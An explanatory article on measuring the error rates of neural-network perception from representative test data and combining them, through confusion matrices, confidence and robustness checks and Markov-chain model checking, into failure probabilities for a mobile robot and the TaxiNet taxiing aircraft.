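# Quantifying the uncertainty of neural-network perception with representative test data, and what it means for system safety guarantees

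## What uncertainty does a neural network bring into an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine that acts on its surroundings without a human operator choosing each action. Examples include warehouse robots, driverless cars and aircraft that steer themselves along a taxiway. Many of these machines perceive the world through a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the program performs well on example data. Neural networks process camera images and laser scans well, but they make mistakes, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs that will cause them. To argue that the whole machine is safe, an engineer has to measure how often and in what way the network errs, then work out how those errors affect the machine's behaviour. The research described here does this by combining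 statistics with formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove properties of programs and machines.

### The control loop

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divide an autonomous system into four components. A sensor, such as a camera, takes a reading of the world. The perception network turns that reading into an estimate of the state of the world, for instance the machine's distance from an obstacle. The controller, which is usually conventional software, picks an action on the basis of the estimate. The physical dynamics carry the machine into a new state, where the sensor takes its next reading. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, write the same loop as four equations, with x(t) for the true state at time step t:

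- sensor: y(t) = g(x(t), v(t))
- perception network: z(t) = h(y(t))
- controller: u(t) = c(z(t))
- dynamics: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The term v(t) represents any disturbance to the sensor. The controller's equation uses only the estimate z(t), not the true state x(t).

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a controller design method called DeepDECS, gives a small example. A mobile robot travels between two locations through a series of waypoints, and another moving agent may cross its path. At each waypoint, a network takes five numbers (the horizontal and vertical distance to the other agent, and that agent's speed, angle and rate of turn) and predicts whether the robot is on a collision course. The controller then sends the robot on or makes it wait and check again. Collisions here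 cause damage and delay but no catastrophe, so the designers want to keep them rare without making the robot wait at every waypoint.

### What test accuracy leaves out

The usual measure of a network's quality is its accuracy, the share of correct answers on labelled inputs not used in training. Calinescu and colleagues report results for the robot's network on 49,000 test inputs, with the following totals.

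| True situation | Network reports a collision course | Network reports no collision course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 5,088 | 533 | 5,621 |
| Not on a collision course | 9,713 | 33,666 | 43,379 |

A table of this kind is a confusion matrix, with a row for each true state and a column for each state the network can report. The network's accuracy here is 79.1%. A program that always reported "no collision course" would score 88.5% on the same data, but it would miss every collision course. The error rates within each row are more informative than overall accuracy. The network misses 9.5% of real collision courses and raises a false alarm in 22.4% of harmless encounters. A miss may end in a crash, while a false alarm causes a short wait.

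Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Only 11.5% of the test inputs show a collision course, whereas Calinescu and colleagues put the figure at 25% of encounters in their model of the robot's journey. With that mix, the network would score 80.8% and the constant program 75%, reversing their order on the test inputs even though neither program has changed. The error rate within each row stays the same when the mix changes, so analyses of the whole system use those rates.

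The feedback loop adds another difficulty, because the controller's actions affect which states the machine enters and therefore which inputs the network receives next. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. TaxiNet placed the aircraft correctly in 84% of images from the centre line but in only 25% of those from the outermost zone on the left. A steering mistake can therefore take the aircraft to a place where further mistakes are more likely, which the overall accuracy of 62% does not show.

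Any error rate, whether for a row or for the whole table, applies to a particular set of conditions. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate, such as taxiways at one airport in daylight. A representative test dataset is a set of labelled inputs, unused in training, that analysts assume to be independent draws from the distribution of inputs the network will receive in that domain. For the taxiway example, it might consist of photographs from randomly chosen daylight journeys. The choice of domain can change the error rate considerably. Watson and colleagues report that TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91.25% of images in a bright dataset and 53.87% in a dark one.

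### Safety as a probability

If some errors are unavoidable, a requirement that nothing ever goes wrong is of little use, and designers set a probability instead. The robot must finish its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.9. Calinescu and colleagues write this in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal notation for such requirements:

P[¬collision U done] ≥ 0.9

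¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the expression in brackets describes a run with no collision until the journey is done. "Until" also requires the journey to end, so a robot that stood still forever would not satisfy the expression. An analyst who wants to know the probability, rather than test it against a limit, leaves the limit out, as Păsăreanu and colleagues do when they compute the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway.

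The calculation needs a model of the system, and the simplest suitable one is a Markov chain, a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The probabilities out of each state add up to one and depend only on that state. In the robot's chain, for example, the other agent is nearby with probability 0.8 when the robot reaches a waypoint, and a nearby agent is on a collision course with probability 0.25.

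Probabilistic model checking computes, exactly or numerically, the probability that such a model satisfies a stated property. PRISM and Storm are widely used tools for this. A robot that never waits collides at a waypoint with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so it gets through safely with probability 0.8 and fails the requirement. Simulating many journeys would give an estimate of the same figure, but a model checker accounts for every possible path through the model, however rare. The accuracy of its answer still depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the model.

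### Verifying the network and verifying the system

Researchers use the phrase "formal verification" both for proofs about a neural network and for the analysis of a whole system. A typical proof about a network f shows that it is locally robust at one input x, meaning that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a small distance ε of x. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs around x, which testing cannot do.

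Proving properties of large networks is also hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between verification programs. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute and a time limit. For example, a problem might use an image classifier, one picture and a value of ε. The largest network in the 2026 contest had 138 million parameters, and the organisers set 18 problems on it with a total time limit of six hours. The paper still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

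Some checks on a network are proofs, but Calinescu and colleagues also use a check without a proof, which passes an answer if the network's confidence in it, after a statistical correction, is at least 0.8. The term "network check" covers both kinds. It means a test that takes one input and the network's answer to it, and returns pass or fail.

A network can be proven robust and still give the wrong answer. A program that always reports "no collision course" is locally robust at every input because its answer never changes. A correct answer at one input also doesn't guarantee that the robot completes its journey, which depends on the controller, the dynamics and all the later readings as well. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly distinguishes open-loop methods, which examine a network's inputs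 and outputs, from closed-loop methods, which follow the network and the dynamics together over many time steps.

Model checking addresses the whole journey, but it needs a manageable model of every component. The controller and the dynamics are usually easy enough to model, but the camera and the network are not. A TaxiNet image has 360 × 200 colour pixels, or 216,000 values. At the usual 256 levels per value, the number of possible images has more than half a million digits, so a Markov chain with a state for each image is infeasible. There is also no agreed equation for how weather, light and the condition of the camera turn a position on a taxiway into an image. Cleaveland and colleagues describe it as an open question how to build a model of the camera and network that provably never overstates the system's safety.

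Some researchers replace the camera with a model of it. One problem set in the 2026 competition uses a network that generates a taxiway image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the environment. A verification program can then treat the image generator and the controller as a single network with four inputs. The resulting proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

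Păsăreanu and colleagues instead leave the images out of the system model. They replace the camera and network with a perception abstraction, a small probabilistic model that gives the probability of each possible network output for each true state. Its size depends on the number of states, not the number of network parameters. The probabilities come from the rows of the network's confusion matrix.

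### Random errors and unknown error rates

The randomness in a trained network's behavior comes from the images it receives. Its parameters are fixed, and in normal operation the same image produces the same answer every time. But Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that many different images correspond to a single position of the aircraft, because light, weather and sensor faults vary. The network is right on some of these images and wrong on others, so in a model that records only the position, an error appears random.

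This is aleatory (or "aleatoric") uncertainty, the kind that remains in a throw of dice even when the odds are known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, in this case about the odds themselves. The robot's network missed 533 of 5,621 collision courses, or 9.5%, but its true miss rate may be somewhat different. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 8.7% to 10.2%, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. With a hundredth of the data, the interval would be roughly ten times as wide. More testing narrows the interval but does not change how often the network misses collisions.

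Calinescu and colleagues class the uncertainty that DeepDECS handles as aleatory, and so irreducible, because the network does not learn while in operation. That is reasonable for a fixed network and a fixed list of states, but changing the model can change which uncertainty counts as irreducible. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a richer model can often explain what a coarser one treats as noise. For example, once the model's state includes the lighting, part of the apparent randomness in TaxiNet's errors becomes a known difference between the error rates for bright and dark images.

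More data do not always reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a simple example in which a hidden coin toss fixes the label of one type of input and has no effect on the other type. No amount of data from the unaffected type reveals how the coin fell, but a single observation of the affected type does. Similarly, a million extra daylight images may leave the error rate at night as uncertain as before. A larger test therefore helps when more of the same data can remove the uncertainty, but cases like Young's require a different kind of data.

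Readers from machine learning may know "epistemic" in a narrower sense. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review comparing usage in physics and machine learning, notes that machine-learning researchers usually mean uncertainty about a network's parameters after training. Here the parameters are fixed, and the uncertainty is about how often the trained network errs.

### From test data to a claim about the system

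The robot's figures are simple enough to follow the whole argument by hand. It starts with test inputs that represent the encounters the robot will have. The confusion matrix for those inputs gives a miss rate of 0.095 and a false-alarm rate of 0.224, and these two numbers take the place of the sensor and the network in the Markov chain. Suppose that the controller makes the robot wait whenever the network reports a collision course and sends it on otherwise. Each look at a waypoint then has one of three outcomes:

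- the robot goes on safely, with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.776 = 0.666;
- it goes on and collides, with probability 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.095 = 0.019;
- it waits and looks again, with probability 0.315.

Let p be the probability that the robot gets past the waypoint without a collision. After a wait the robot is back where it started, so p = 0.666 + 0.315p, which gives p = 0.972. A model checker solves equations like this, usually many more of them at once. A journey past one such waypoint meets the requirement of 0.9, but a journey past four falls just short, with a probability of 0.972⁴, or about 0.89.

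The equation uses the same error rates at every look, even when the robot looks at the same agent twice in quick succession. The engineer is therefore claiming that the robot passes a waypoint safely with probability 0.972 if its encounters resemble the test data, the measured rates are close to the true ones, and a mistake at one look does not make a mistake at the next more likely.

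## Why combine test data with formal checks of the network?

A calculation based on a miss rate of 9.5% gives a "no collision course" answer the same weight whether the network scored it far above the alternative or only slightly above. The robot could tell these cases apart from the input and the network's internal scores, but finding out how often answers with a clear lead in score are right takes labelled data, which the robot lacks. The first stage of DeepDECS combines the two kinds of information. Engineers run one or more network checks on every test input, then use the labels to count how often the network is right when a check passes and when it fails. In operation, the robot runs the same checks on each new reading to determine which error rates apply.

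### Splitting the test data

Each check returns pass or fail, so n checks divide the test dataset into 2ⁿ groups, one for each combination of results. With two checks, the four groups are the inputs that pass both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Calinescu and colleagues build a separate confusion matrix for each group. A network with K possible answers therefore needs K² × 2ⁿ counts, which is 8 for the robot with one check and 36 for a network with three answers and two checks. Each extra check doubles the number of counts and leaves fewer test inputs for each.

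The counts then become probabilities. Let k be the true class (here, whether or not the robot is on a collision course), k′ the class the network reports, and v the combination of check results. C_v[k, k′] is the number of test inputs in group v with true class k and answer k′, and N_k is the number of test inputs with true class k in all groups together. The estimate is

p(k′, v | k) = C_v[k, k′] / N_k

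This estimates the probability that the network answers k′ and the checks return v, given that the true class is k. The estimate approaches the true value as the dataset grows, provided that the dataset is representative. Because N_k covers all the groups, the probabilities for any one k add up to one, as they must in the Markov chain, because every reading produces exactly one answer and one combination of check results.

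Without checks, the formula gives the ordinary row rates from the previous section. Calinescu and colleagues keep this option for systems with too little time to run checks, or whose engineers cannot access the network's inputs because of a licence.

### The confidence check and the robustness check

A classifier gives each possible answer a score, converts the scores into numbers that add up to one, and reports the answer with the largest number. That number is the network's confidence. A network is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise at other levels. Trained networks are often poorly calibrated, so Calinescu and colleagues apply temperature scaling, a correction that divides all the scores by one constant T before the conversion. For scores s₁ to s_K, the corrected confidence in answer i is

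exp(sᵢ/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(s_K/T))

Suppose a network gives its two answers scores of 3 and 0. Its confidence in the higher-scoring answer is 0.95 with T = 1, 0.82 with T = 2 and 0.73 with T = 3. The answer stays the same because dividing both scores by a positive T doesn't change which is larger. With the threshold at 0.8, this input passes the confidence check with T = 2 and fails it with T = 3.

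An input passes the other check if there is a proof that the network is locally robust there with ε = 0.05, where the distance between inputs is straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The robot's distances and angles are scaled to a maximum of 1. If that maximum corresponds to the simulator's limits, a change of 0.05 is half a unit of horizontal distance (the radius of the simulated robot) or 9 degrees in the other agent's heading.

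The proof comes from GloRo Net, a framework by Leino and colleagues that adds a layer to the network. This layer uses the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If m is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, and L is the Lipschitz constant of that gap, then changing the input by at most ε changes the gap by at most Lε. When m is greater than Lε, no such change can give another answer the highest score. With L = 10 and ε = 0.05, the gap can change by at most 0.5, so a gap of 1.2 proves robustness and a gap of 0.4 does not.

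An input that fails this check may still be robust, because the constant L reflects the steepest change anywhere in the input space, and the network may respond much more gently near that input. Passing this check proves something about the network's behaviour around one input, whereas passing the confidence check only means that a number exceeded a threshold. Calinescu and colleagues call an input "verified" if it passes either check, so "verified" in their results does not always imply a proof.

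### The robot's counts

The worked example in the DeepDECS paper uses the confidence check alone, which splits the 49,000 test inputs as follows.

| True situation | Confidence check | Network reports a collision course | Network reports no collision course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 | 2,482 |
| On a collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 | 3,139 |
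| Not on a collision course | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 | 26,361 |
| Not on a collision course | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 | 17,018 |

Dividing the four counts in the first two rows by the total of 5,621 collision courses gives 0.410, 0.032, 0.496 and 0.063, which add up to one apart from rounding. The same calculation for the 43,379 harmless encounters gives 0.029, 0.579, 0.195 and 0.198.

The printed example has different numbers because Calinescu and colleagues divide each count by the total of its own row in the table above, 2,482 or 3,139. This gives 0.93, 0.07, 0.89 and 0.11 for the collision courses. These add up to 2, so they cannot be the probabilities that the paper's formula defines. One of the printed fractions also has 242 where the matrix has 180. This looks like a typing error, because the printed result of 0.07 fits 180, while 242 would give 0.10.

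The row-by-row figure of 0.93 is the share of collision courses that the network recognises among those that pass the check. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, a 2022 preprint by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, shows the same row-by-row values in a chart and defines them this way, so the later example may have taken them from there. These values leave out how often the check passes, which is 44% of the time for collision courses and 61% for harmless encounters. Multiplying 0.93 by 0.44 gives the correct figure, 0.41. The software takes the counts as input, not the printed probabilities, so the mistake need not have affected the other results.

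The paper also numbers the classes in two ways. Class 1 means a collision course in the worked example, but no collision course in the description of the training data. Swapping the labels would change the miss rate from 9.5% to 22.4%. The correct rate is 9.5%, because elsewhere the paper gives the network's accuracy as 91% on collision courses and 78% on other encounters, which agrees with the table above.

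The size of the dataset is harder to explain. Calinescu and colleagues describe collecting 10,000 collision and 10,000 no-collision datapoints in a simulator, training the network on 80% of them and testing it on the rest. That would leave 4,000 test inputs, not 49,000, and about half of them should show a collision course instead of 11.5%. In the preprint, they describe 6,000 datapoints of each kind, which would leave 2,400 for testing, yet the error rates match those in the published paper to two decimal places.

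A footnote in the published paper confirms that the example's numbers are actual values from the evaluation. A separate batch of simulated encounters, with collisions left to occur by chance, would explain both the size and the mix of the test data, but neither version of the paper describes one. The project website of Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues links to a public repository with the datasets and networks, which could settle the question. The argument for the robot's safety starts from the claim that the test inputs represent its encounters, and readers can't judge that claim without knowing how the inputs were collected.

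### How much the check adds

The robot needs to know how likely a collision course is once it has the network's answer, which is the reverse of what the formula gives. Bayes' rule makes the conversion, starting from the 25% of nearby agents that are on a collision course in the authors' model of the journey. For an answer of "no collision course" that passed the check, the chance of a collision course is

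0.25 × 0.032 / (0.25 × 0.032 + 0.75 × 0.579) = 0.018

The same calculation for all four combinations gives these results.

| Network's answer | Confidence check | Share of encounters with a nearby agent | Chance of a collision course |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision course | Passed | 44% | 1.8% |
| No collision course | Failed | 16% | 9.6% |
| Collision course | Passed | 12% | 82% |
| Collision course | Failed | 27% | 46% |

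Without the check, the chance of a collision course is 3.9% after the answer "no collision course" and 57% after the answer "collision course". Nearly three quarters of the "no collision course" answers pass the check, and their risk is less than half the 3.9% average. The risk for the rest is about two and a half times the average. A robot that runs the check can therefore go on when this answer passes and look again when it fails. When a "collision course" answer fails the check, the chance of a collision course falls from 57% to slightly under 50%.

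The gap between 1.8% and 9.6% is much wider than the gap between the network's miss rates, which are 7% for collision courses that pass the check and 11% for those that fail. Most of the difference comes from the harmless encounters. The network clears 95% of those that pass the check but only half of those that fail, so missed collision courses make up a smaller share of the encounters it clears after a passed check. Putting the example's printed values into Bayes' rule gives 2.4% and 6.8% instead, which underestimates the risk after a failed check by more than a quarter.

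The confidence itself cannot replace the counting, even if it is calibrated. A calibrated confidence of at least 0.8 should mean that at least 80% of all answers are right, but not necessarily 80% of each kind of answer. Over all the inputs that passed, 95% of the answers were correct. But the network reported a collision course for 3,568 of these inputs, and only 2,302 of those reports, or 65%, were correct.

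The mix of cases probably explains much of this. If the network learned from equal numbers of collision courses and harmless encounters, as described in the paper, its confidence may suit conditions where both are equally common. With that mix, the measured rates would make 93% of the passed "collision course" reports correct. Collision courses are much rarer in the test dataset, so false alarms make up a larger share of the reports. DeepDECS avoids the problem because it uses the confidence only to sort the inputs. It calculates error rates from the labelled data within each true class, and the engineer supplies the mix separately.

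### A network can be robust and wrong

The constant program is robust everywhere, so the robustness check would put the whole test dataset into one group and add no information. Real networks vary their answers, and passing the check often goes with a correct answer. A simplified case shows why, and when this stops being true.

Suppose the network's input is a single number between 0 and 1, test inputs are spread evenly over this range, and the robot is on a collision course whenever the number is below 0.50. A network that switches its answer at 0.53 is wrong only between 0.50 and 0.53. These errors all lie within 0.05 of the switching point, so they fail the robustness check, and the network is correct on every input that passes. A second network switches at 0.70 and is wrong between 0.50 and 0.70. It is robust at every input below 0.65, so three quarters of its errors pass the check. Its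 accuracy is 80% overall and 83% among the inputs that pass.

The robustness check measures how far an input is from the point where the network's answer changes. This distance helps to find errors if the answer changes in roughly the right place, and an engineer needs labelled data to check that. The confidence check has the same weakness, since a network can be confident but wrong about a whole region of inputs.

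For the robot, Calinescu and colleagues also report in the preprint that the network recognised 94% of collision courses where the robustness proof succeeded and 83% where it did not. For harmless encounters, the corresponding figures were 90% and about 50%. On this test dataset, the network was therefore more accurate where robustness was proven, with a large difference in false alarms and a moderate one in misses.

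Together, the two checks could sort inputs into four groups, but for the robot one group was empty, because every input that passed the confidence check also passed the robustness check. (The preprint's caption states the reverse, which contradicts the group it lists as empty.) An empty group is expected when a network has only two possible answers, because both checks then set a minimum for the gap between the two scores. Confidence depends only on this gap and reaches 0.8 when it is about 1.39 × T, while the robustness proof succeeds when it exceeds Lε. The inputs that pass the stricter check are therefore a subset of those that pass the other. Two checks with different names may measure almost the same thing, so an engineer who wants independent evidence should look at how each one works.

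The group that passed only the robustness check provides the clearest evidence that a network's wrong answers can be robust. In this group, the network recognised 96% of the collision courses but also reported a collision course in roughly half of the harmless encounters. Each of these false alarms was proven to persist under any input change of up to 0.05.

Calinescu and colleagues are less careful here than their method allows. When setting up their evaluation, they assume that inputs passing an established check will have higher accuracy, so they ask only whether such inputs are common enough to be useful. A robustness proof does not guarantee higher accuracy, though their measurements support the assumption for the networks they tested. In one of the largest differences, cited in a footnote, the network was right on 95% of harmless encounters that passed the confidence check and 50% of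 those that failed.

The method does not depend on the assumption. In one of the paper's examples, a perverse check passes wrong answers and fails right ones. The confusion matrices would show this pattern, and a controller could use the answers that failed. The paper compares this to a weather forecast that is always wrong, which is as useful as one that is always right once its users have noticed. If a check passed inputs at random, the error rates would be the same for the inputs that passed and those that failed, and the controller could ignore the check. The paper also includes a proof that adding a check never rules out a controller that was available without it, though this holds for exact probabilities, not for estimates from a small number of test inputs.

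A robustness proof for an input recorded at night is as valid as one for an input recorded at noon, because it depends only on the network and the input. By contrast, the 94% accuracy was measured on the test dataset, and accuracy may be quite different under conditions that the dataset does not cover.

Even the proof may cover less than it appears to, because the significance of ε depends on the type of input. For the robot, an ε of 0.05 is a noticeable change in distance or heading. For a TaxiNet image, which has 216,000 values between 0 and 1, the same distance is tiny. Brightening the whole image by one level out of 255 moves it by about 1.8, which is 36 times the distance such a proof would cover. The proof would therefore rule out the effect of very faint noise but not of a passing cloud.

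### How often inputs pass, and what checking costs

A check is of little use if almost every input fails it. The confidence check passed 28,843 of the robot's 49,000 test inputs, or 59%. If collision courses made up 25% of encounters, as they do in the model of the journey, 57% of inputs would pass. The preprint's error rates imply that roughly two thirds of the robot's inputs passed the robustness check.

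Calinescu and colleagues also applied both checks to a network that classifies a driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The system is for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over, and its inputs include eye movement, heart rate and data from the car. Slightly under half of the test inputs passed the robustness check, and well over half passed when the confidence check was used. Accuracy was again higher among the inputs that passed.

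The engineer controls these shares through the two thresholds. Raising the confidence threshold or the distance ε makes a check harder to pass, which usually leaves a smaller group with fewer errors. For a network with two possible answers, a confidence threshold of 0.5 would pass every input, so the check wouldn't separate them. It is safest to fix both thresholds before looking at the test results. If an engineer tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best error rates, some of the improvement will be luck, and the rates will be worse in operation than on the test dataset.

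The controller uses the check results, so the system has to run the checks on every reading while it operates. On an ordinary laptop, the time per answer ranged from 0.2 milliseconds for the confidence check alone to 110.2 milliseconds for both checks on the driver network. Calinescu and colleagues consider even the longer time acceptable for the driver system, because the United Nations regulation that inspired it allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable. But 110.2 milliseconds would be too long for a system that has to check every frame from a camera at 30 frames per second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame.

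The robot's network is also very small. It has about 1,000 parameters, calculated from its published architecture, against 138 million for the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. The DeepDECS paper recommends that competition as a source of other checks, provided they are fast enough to run during operation. The time limit for problems on that largest network averaged 20 minutes, about 11,000 times as long as the slowest check in the DeepDECS experiments. A verifier can take that long in a laboratory, but a robot at a waypoint needs the result before it moves.

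The Lipschitz method is faster because it computes the constant once and then needs only the gap between the scores for each input. It is less precise on large networks because the usual bound on the constant is the product of the bounds for the separate layers, which can greatly exceed the true value when there are many layers. The proofs remain valid, but fewer inputs pass, and more of those that fail have answers that are both robust and correct. For a large camera network, an engineer may therefore have to choose between a robustness check that few inputs pass and a confidence check that provides no proof. The engineer would need the confusion matrices from both checks to see which better separates right answers from wrong ones.

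## How do perception error rates become a probability of system failure?

The robot at its waypoint can collide after a single wrong answer, but an aircraft steering along a taxiway usually fails more gradually. One bad reading turns it slightly, and after the next reading the controller either corrects the turn or adds to it. The probability of failure therefore depends on the sequence of errors and on how the controller responds to each. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate this probability for TaxiNet by combining the network's error rates with a model of how the aircraft steers and moves.

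### Joining the parts

For each image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. A Markov chain with finitely many states cannot represent every possible value, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divide both ranges into classes.

| Class | Range |
|---|---|
| Position: far left | −8.0 to −4.8 m |
| Position: left | −4.8 to −1.6 m |
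| Position: centre | −1.6 to 1.6 m |
| Position: right | 1.6 to 4.8 m |
| Position: far right | 4.8 to 8.0 m |
| Heading: left | −35 to −11.67° |
| Heading: straight | −11.67 to 11.66° |
| Heading: right | 11.66 to 35° |

Five positions and three headings give 15 combinations. Beyond them lie two kinds of failure, with limits that came from the study's industrial partner. The aircraft leaves the taxiway if it is more than 8 metres from the centre line, and it becomes difficult to manoeuvre if its heading is more than 35 degrees off. In PCTL, the two questions are

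P=? [F |cte| > 8 m] and P=? [F |he| > 35°]

Here cte (cross-track error) is the distance from the line, he (heading error) is the angle, and F means "eventually". TaxiNet's outputs always lie within the ranges in the table, so its estimates can never indicate that the aircraft has failed. The aircraft in the model can still fail, because the model keeps the aircraft's true state separate from the network's estimate.

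The perception abstraction connects perception error rates to the probability of system failure. It uses α(s, y), the probability that the network outputs y when the true state is s, estimated as before from the rows of the confusion matrix. The matrix below is for heading and was measured on the study's 11,108 test images.

| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right | Total |
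|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

When an aircraft points straight, TaxiNet classifies its heading as straight with probability 0.675, left with probability 0.304 and right with probability 0.021. It correctly classifies 95.7% of leftward headings but only 51.6% of rightward ones.

Let g(y) be the controller's action for an estimate y, such as a right turn, and let f(s, u) be the state that follows when the aircraft takes action u in state s. Watson and colleagues write the whole composition in one line, here with the current state s restored to f, where the printed formula omits it:

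P(s, s′) = Σ_y α(s, y) · [f(s, g(y)) = s′]

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. To calculate one row of P, an analyst starts from a true state and works out, for each estimate the network might output, which state the controller and dynamics would take the aircraft to. The analyst then adds the estimate's probability to the entry for that state. Estimates that produce the same action add to the same entry, so an error that doesn't change the action has no effect on the result. The construction needs only labelled images and the network's outputs for them, not the camera or the network's parameters.

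Păsăreanu and colleagues call the abstraction conservative because it maps each state to every possible estimate. The heading table shows a limit to this. None of the 2,101 leftward headings produced the answer "right", so the model gives that error a probability of exactly zero, although nothing prevents it from happening on a future image. (They also compute confidence intervals for the estimated probabilities.)

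### Two control steps

Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre and points straight. TaxiNet gets the position right in 84% of images from the centre and the heading right in 67.5% of images with a straight heading. In the model, these errors are independent, so both readings are right with probability 0.84 × 0.675 = 0.57. In the other 43% of cases, the controller receives the wrong position, the wrong heading, or both.

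No heading failure can happen at the first step, since one turn takes the heading only from straight to left or right. Two turns in the same direction are needed, and the usual way to get them is this:

1. The aircraft points straight, but the network reports left (probability 0.304). The controller steers right to correct the supposed error, and the aircraft now points right.
2. The aircraft points right, but the network again reports left (probability 0.107). The controller steers right once more, and the heading passes 35 degrees.

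Multiplying the two probabilities gives 3.3%, but the full calculation with the tables and model code that Păsăreanu and colleagues published gives about 0.98%. The result is lower because the controller also uses the position estimate, so it does not turn right after every leftward reading, and only about three in ten of these double misreadings end in failure.

The mirror image of this route starts when the network reports a straight heading as right, which happens in 2.1% of cases. The network must then report a leftward heading as right, and that error has a count of zero. The aircraft therefore never fails this way in the model, and nearly all of the 0.98% comes from rightward headings reported as leftward.

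The network makes that error on only 211 images, or 1.9% of the dataset. An engineer looking at overall accuracy could easily ignore them and focus on the 744 rightward headings that the network classified as straight. If retraining corrected all 744, heading accuracy would rise from 70.0% to 76.7%, but the two-step failure probability would hardly change. Correcting the 211 errors instead would raise accuracy to only 71.9% but remove almost all of the two-step risk.

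The effect of a perception error depends on how the controller responds. When the aircraft points right and the network reports straight, the controller may miss a chance to turn back, but it usually has no reason to turn further right. If the network reports left instead, the controller turns the aircraft further right. The confusion matrix alone doesn't capture this difference, because it counts errors without recording what each one makes the aircraft do.

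### A guard mined from the network

The robustness and confidence checks described earlier were not available for TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues give three reasons: the network outputs numbers instead of classes, it contains a type of neuron called an exponential linear unit (ELU), and they had no access to the training data. For their check, they instead used logical rules mined from the network itself.

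Each rule describes a pattern of neuron values inside the network that tends to accompany bad outputs. For example, a rule might flag an output as suspect if one neuron's value is below one threshold and another's is above a second. TaxiNet has three layers of such neurons, with 100, 50 and 10 neurons, shortly before its output. Checking the rules on a new image requires no labels, because the network already computes these values to produce its output.

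The rules serve as a run-time guard. If an image fails the check, the system discards the reading and takes another, and if too many readings fail in a row, it aborts or goes into a safe mode. The controller therefore never receives a reading that failed, whereas in DeepDECS it receives the answer together with the check result and can act on both.

The model needs two changes. One is the probability β that an image passes, which is 9,125 / 11,108 = 0.821. The other is a new confusion matrix built only from the images that passed, because the controller acts only on those. Păsăreanu and colleagues use a single β for every state but note that a separate value for each would be more precise. If images of a rightward heading failed more often than others, for instance, a single β would understate how often an aircraft already turning off course has to take another reading.

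| | All images | Images that passed the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Position accuracy | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Heading accuracy | 69.99% | 76% |

Of the 1,983 images that failed the guard's check, the network had the position right in about 47% and the heading right in about 42%. The guard is therefore better than chance at finding bad readings, but it also discards many good ones. It misses roughly two thirds of all heading errors.

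The guard reduces heading failures by a larger proportion than it reduces heading errors. With the guarded tables, the probability of a heading failure within two steps falls from 0.98% to about 0.43%, if we ignore aborts. The share of wrong headings falls by only a fifth, from 30% to 24%. If both misreadings on the usual route to failure had also become a fifth less likely, the failure probability would have fallen only to about 0.63% (0.98% × 0.8 × 0.8). The guard must therefore have removed a larger share of the errors on this route than of heading errors overall.

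The comparison leaves out what happens to the readings that fail. An aircraft that aborts stays on the taxiway but doesn't finish its journey, and an airport would care about both. An engineer also needs to set the rules, like the thresholds of the other checks, before looking at the images used to measure their benefit.

### Longer runs

A taxiing aircraft takes many more than two steps, but the calculation uses the same matrix P, with failure as a state that the system never leaves. If x lists the probability of starting in each state, then xP^H gives the probability of being in each state after H steps. The entry for the failure state is the probability that the system has failed by then.

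Watson and colleagues illustrate their version with a system that has two working states. From state 1, it stays there with probability 0.6, moves to state 2 with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.2. From state 2, it moves to state 1 with probability 0.2, stays with probability 0.7 and fails with probability 0.1. Starting from state 1, the chance of failure within two steps is

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

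The terms cover failure at the first step, failure after staying in state 1 and failure after moving to state 2. The probability of failure within three steps is 0.446. The calculation for TaxiNet has the same form, with more states and with probabilities from the confusion matrices.

Watson and colleagues report a 0.307 probability that the aircraft fails over 40 steps by straying too far from the centre line. This result pools the images from all lighting conditions, as the original study did. It is the worst case over all starting distributions in which the aircraft is centred and straight with probability at least 0.9, so the most dangerous starting state may have a probability of up to 0.1. If that state always led to failure, an aircraft known to start centred and straight would fail with probability (0.307 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.23. Its failure probability in the model is therefore between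 0.23 and 0.31.

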